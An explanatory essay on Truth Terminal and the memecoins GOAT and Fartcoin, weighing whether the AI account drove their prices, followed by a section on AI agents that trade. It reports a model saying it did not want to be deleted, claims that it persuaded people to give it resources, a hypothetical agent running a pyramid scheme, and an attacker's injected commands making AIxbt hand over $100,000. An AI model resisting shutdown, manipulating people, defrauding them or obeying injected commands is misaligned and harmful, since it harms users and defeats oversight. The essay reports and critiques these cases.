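Several news outlets wrote that Truth Terminal had endorsed Fartcoin. A week after the launch, The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) named Fartcoin as one of the endorsed coins, and Jaupi used the same word in December. Around 21 October, BeInCrypto reported more cautiously that the account "also mentions" Fartcoin and other coins that people had found in the Infinite Backrooms logs. None of them quotes or dates a post. The reporters may have seen a real endorsement, or they may have counted the original conversation or the coins in the wallet as one.

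Without a dated post, nobody can check whether the price jumped after it. If Truth Terminal promoted Fartcoin in those first days, the effect was small compared with the coin's later rise. The coin fell by more than 30 percent in the 24 hours before The Block's article of 25 October. On 30 October it traded at about two cents, for a market capitalization of roughly $20 million, less than 1 percent of its January peak.

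### What GOAT shows about endorsements

The evidence for GOAT is better because the endorsement has a known time and wording. According to Squiffs, the coin started at a market capitalization of $4,000 and climbed to $19 million as the account drew attention to it. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put it at just under $300 million about a week after the endorsement. But traders had begun buying before the endorsement, and by the end of that week they were also reacting to the viral story that an AI had launched the coin.

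Ayrey also had a part in the endorsement. According to Solana Compass's *Truth Terminal*, he told the BBC that he had asked the model several times whether it backed the coin, and that he approved the post because every answer was yes. Repeating the question makes a fluke less likely, but the question itself could still have prompted the answer by putting the coin's name in front of a model that already kept bringing up goatse.

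Typos in the account's posts provided something closer to an experiment. Around 20 October, traders noticed them and concluded that a human was writing the posts. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (Hoang, 2024) reported that GOAT lost half its value in a day. Ayrey replied that language models imitate text, including its mistakes, and that a less polished model makes more of them. The price then partly recovered.

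What traders believed about who was writing the posts changed that day, while the model and the coin stayed the same, so the belief that an AI was behind the account probably supported a good part of the price. This is only one episode, and a coin that has just risen more than 70,000-fold can halve for many reasons, but the recovery after Ayrey's explanation makes the connection more convincing. The episode also suggests that the model's actual independence hardly mattered to the price, since a person secretly writing the posts would have had the same effect for as long as traders were fooled.

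A post from a human's account could move a price too. In late October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's X account and promoted their own coin, which reached a market capitalization of $25 million within hours, more than GOAT's $19 million in its early rally. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey later blamed a man in Australia who was gambling away the proceeds at online casinos. The coin didn't need an AI's endorsement, only a post from an account that traders were watching. The comparison is imperfect, though, because traders trusted Ayrey's account mainly as a source of news about Truth Terminal.

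### Other explanations for Fartcoin's rise

Fartcoin rose fastest in percentage terms in its first hours and weeks, but almost 90 percent of its peak dollar value came after mid-November, a month or more after the launch. An October endorsement is a poor explanation for a dollar rise that came mostly in December and January.

The whole market was rising for part of that time. Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November, and traders expected friendlier regulation. McGrath reports that memecoins gained $41 billion in market capitalization after the election, reaching as much as $137 billion. That is an increase of roughly 40 percent, while Fartcoin rose 16-fold, from two cents on 30 October to about 33 cents in mid-November.

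AI-themed coins had their own boom. Fortune (2024) reported in late October that excitement over GOAT and its imitators had brought Solana a record of almost 9 million daily active users. Projects that let people launch coins for AI agents followed in October and November. According to Yu and colleagues, the combined value of AI-agent coins peaked in January 2025, the same month Fartcoin did.

This is what one would expect from contagion, in which a rally in one coin leads people to buy similar ones. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Conlon and colleagues, which found that rallies spread between related memecoins regardless of their fundamentals, and that social media speculation drives the buying. A trader who had missed GOAT's rally could buy Fartcoin as the next coin with the same story. In that case, Truth Terminal would have helped start the boom without doing anything specifically for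 Fartcoin.

Contagion can't be the whole explanation either. In one week of December, Fartcoin tripled while GOAT fell by 2 percent, and Squiffs noted that Fartcoin was moving independently of GOAT, which traders had expected it to follow. Fartcoin also kept rising through that month's memecoin selloff. GOAT's fall also counts against Truth Terminal as the cause, since GOAT was the coin most closely tied to the account and should have benefited from any new interest in it.

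Publicity outside crypto probably helped. The talk show host Stephen Colbert mentioned Fartcoin on 18 December, the night before McGrath reported that it had passed $1 billion. But the coin had already reached $850 million that Monday, so Colbert was reacting to the rise more than causing it. By then the joke was about the price, and holders enjoyed pointing out that something called Fartcoin was worth more than some publicly traded companies. The high price brought attention, which brought buyers, and this cycle could continue without new posts from Truth Terminal.

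### The coins that nobody remembers

Looking only at Fartcoin makes the AI's influence seem larger than it was, because people singled out the coin after it succeeded. In *The Memecoin Phenomenon*, Davide Mancino counted up to 69,046 new Pump.fun coins in a single day in late 2024. Even on the best days, fewer than 2 percent of new coins reached Raydium, the open exchange. With so many attempts, a few coins will do extremely well, and people will find a story to explain each one.

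Many coins with a similar connection to AI had little success. Before GOAT, someone launched a coin in honor of Fi, another AI account on X, but it didn't take off, according to Lazar. SCOOP, which also came from the Backrooms logs, lost more than a third of its value in one morning in October 2024, based on Blockworks' figures for the half of the supply in Truth Terminal's wallet.

AI Forest Coin is a useful comparison because it also began with Truth Terminal. AI Forest Coin's *terminal of truth (source convos)* traces it to three Truth Terminal conversations about a coin backed by trees, with a mechanism called "Proof of Shade". The conversations' ID numbers look like computer timestamps. If so, they date from 19 and 20 July 2024, about ten days after Andreessen's grant. Planting forests was one of Truth Terminal's stated goals, and it came up repeatedly in these conversations. If those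 goals had moved buyers, AI Forest Coin should have done well, but it seems to have stayed obscure while Fartcoin became worth billions on paper. AI Forest Coin may have launched too late to catch the boom, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

A link to Truth Terminal seems to have greatly improved a memecoin's chances of reaching $1 billion, although they were still very poor. Pirate Wires says that people made thousands of memecoins in Truth Terminal's honor, and two coins linked to it, GOAT and Fartcoin, passed $1 billion. If "thousands" means 5,000, that is one in 2,500. At the same rate, 1,200 of the 3 million coins launched on Pump.fun by November 2024 would have reached a billion dollars. The real number was tiny, since Blockworks ranked GOAT ninth among all memecoins when it was worth a little over $800 million. This fits with traders using the account to look for new coins,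 and doesn't require the model to have intended anything.

### Did the model persuade people to make it rich?

Ayrey makes the strongest case for AI influence, beginning with its influence on him. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf through its humor and "stickiness". In an October 2024 post, copied by IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he described a "misaligned language model" that got a human to give it an X account and build tools for it. Early on, the model had told him it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. He said this gave him "a bit of an existential crisis".

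On this view, a model doesn't need to hold a key or sign a transaction, because people act on text they find funny or moving. Ayrey ran the account, Andreessen provided a grant, strangers made coins, and other strangers gave some of those coins away. The grant fits this explanation best, since the model had posted requests for money and Andreessen sent it. A viral post about GOAT went further, describing the affair as the scenario that people worried about AI fear most, in which a goal-driven model charms humans into giving it resources.

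The software engineer Steve Newman (2024) replied on the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?* that this was a story about crypto, not AI. The model had not created GOAT or earned its holdings by trading. People in a subculture that rewards jokes thought the account was funny and gave it coins. Newman also listed common faults in startling AI stories, and three of them apply to Fartcoin to some degree: the AI played no important part, people valued the novelty rather than the quality of the result, and someone was helping behind the scenes.

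Protos argues that Andreessen was funding a man, and that Ayrey, as the owner of the assets, had the legal duties that come with promoting them, such as truthful advertising. The cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer told the BBC that the public was "a bit like an audience wanting to suspend their disbelief", and that current models have no desires when nobody is prompting them.

Stelzer's objection works against the idea of a scheming model, but not against Ayrey's basic observation, because text can persuade people whether or not its author wants anything. A bigger problem for Ayrey's account is that he trained the model on his own conversations and chose which of its possible replies to develop, so it was always likely to be good at amusing him. Ayrey seems aware of the difficulty. He told Agnew that he wasn't sure whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas it spread or the bot he operated.

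People also influenced the model. According to Pirate Wires, Truth Terminal once posted about a coin after another account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. An agent that promotes a stranger's coin under such pressure is not a convincing market manipulator. Truth Terminal also repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money.

Accounts differ on which gifted coins took Truth Terminal's holdings past $1 million. Lazar dates this to 20 October, when GOAT reached $0.52 and the account's 1.93 million GOAT were worth just over $1 million. The Block attributes it to a jump in the value of the account's Fartcoin two days earlier. Either way, other people had chosen the coins and set their price by trading.

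Lazar takes the episode more seriously than Newman does, though he writes that Truth Terminal's rise was "definitely not about AIs acting wholly autonomously" and calls Ayrey the agent's own agent. He is interested in how several systems affected one another. Truth Terminal exchanged posts with Fi, while swarms of bots on X looked for popular memes and promoted coins based on them. Lazar argues that GOAT's rise came partly from this interaction, which nobody could have predicted by studying Truth Terminal alone.

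This leads Lazar to warn about markets with many AI agents. Economists have studied how trading algorithms might collude, but they usually assume the algorithms are coldly rational, whereas agents built on language models can be erratic and strange. Lazar expects these agents to find loopholes and cause new kinds of "flash crash", the sudden collapses that followed the introduction of high-speed trading. He also doubts that markets full of them would still spread information and allocate capital well. GOAT is weak evidence for these claims, because the bots' share of the buying is unknown and people were plainly involved at every step. The argument depends instead on what future agents will be able to do.

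Newman accepts that AIs will someday make money on the internet. He quotes a commenter who called Truth Terminal a possible "tip-of-the-iceberg" and imagined a later version run almost entirely by AI. Newman and Lazar disagree about whether early cases help anyone prepare. Newman finds them more distracting than enlightening, while Lazar thinks that small, absurd shocks can show which institutions need strengthening.

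### Hyperstition

Ayrey and his circle often explain the coins with the word "hyperstition", a blend of "hype" and "superstition". It means a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the idea to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at Warwick University in the 1990s. Its cofounder Nick Land described hyperstition as a science of self-fulfilling prophecies. He thought capitalism was especially sensitive to it, because confidence in an economy helps strengthen that economy.

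Shanahan and Singler call GOAT a vivid illustration. Truth Terminal had written that it would keep posting about its imaginary species "until I manifest it into existence". Little more than a week after its launch, the coin was worth over $500 million on paper. Ayrey pointed out, in a post quoted by Blockworks, that a coin gives people an extra incentive to spread a meme. Anyone who owns the coin profits if the joke reaches more people.

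This describes memecoins well, since their price depends almost entirely on belief. Fartcoin is a less complete example than GOAT because most of what the models imagined, such as the Initial Fartcoin Offering, never happened.

Hyperstition has a serious weakness as an explanation, because people apply the word to fictions that came true and forget the rest. AI Forest Coin's website also tells of a "prophecy" that came to life in the Backrooms, but far fewer people believed it. The concept describes how a coin's story and price can reinforce each other, but it gives no way to predict which story will catch on. Dogecoin went through the same process years earlier without a language model. Truth Terminal added a large supply of stories and a narrator that readers were inclined to treat as having a mind of its own. Shanahan and Singler worry about that inclination, which people with something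 to sell can exploit.

### Agents with their own trading accounts

In October 2024, Blockworks wrote that the real test would come if Truth Terminal became able to sign transactions, perhaps on Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange. Lazar predicted that agents would soon move from promoting memecoins to buying stocks through apps like Robinhood. Both kinds of trading are now available to agents.

Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June 2026. Customers can connect an AI agent to an account and let it trade and make payments within limits they set (Torpey, 2026, *Coinbase Says Let the AI Agents Trade Fartcoin*). The agent can use the main account or a separate one, and it can trade both cryptocurrencies and derivatives. Coinbase planned to add further controls, including a maximum trade size. Robinhood had introduced AI accounts for stock trading a few weeks earlier, in which the agent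 can spend only money the customer has loaded in advance. Robinhood warns customers that they could lose their entire investment.

Such an agent could buy a coin and then promote it, which Truth Terminal could not do. It would still depend on a company that holds the assets and can close the account. Torpey notes that this dependence is hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that agents need crypto because it has no gatekeepers.

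The risks are greater when an agent holds its own key. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) groups them as autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. No bank can freeze an ordinary crypto wallet or reverse a payment from it, so people may be unable to stop a harmful agent or undo what it has done. Addresses don't carry names, which makes the agent hard to trace. An agent can also publish a smart contract, a blockchain program that moves money by fixed rules and usually can't be changed afterward. Marino and Juels imagine a user telling an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launching a pyramid scheme to do so. The scheme's smart contract could keep taking money from victims even after someone shut down the agent.

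Marino and Juels cite Truth Terminal as the most famous agent to use crypto, but Ayrey's control of the wallet makes it a weak example. Their other cases are more relevant. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to send someone a $100 tip but sent coins worth $450,000. An attacker slipped commands to another agent, AIxbt, and got it to hand over $100,000 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. No person approved either payment. They recommend testing agents' blockchain abilities before release, building off switches into the contracts that agents publish, and adapting fraud detection to recognize agents' transactions.

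AI agents will be hard to recognize, as Yu and colleagues found when they tried to tell agents' trades from people's. A blockchain records that a transaction was signed with the right key, but not whether a person or a program signed it. Outsiders knew who controlled Truth Terminal's wallet because Ayrey told them.
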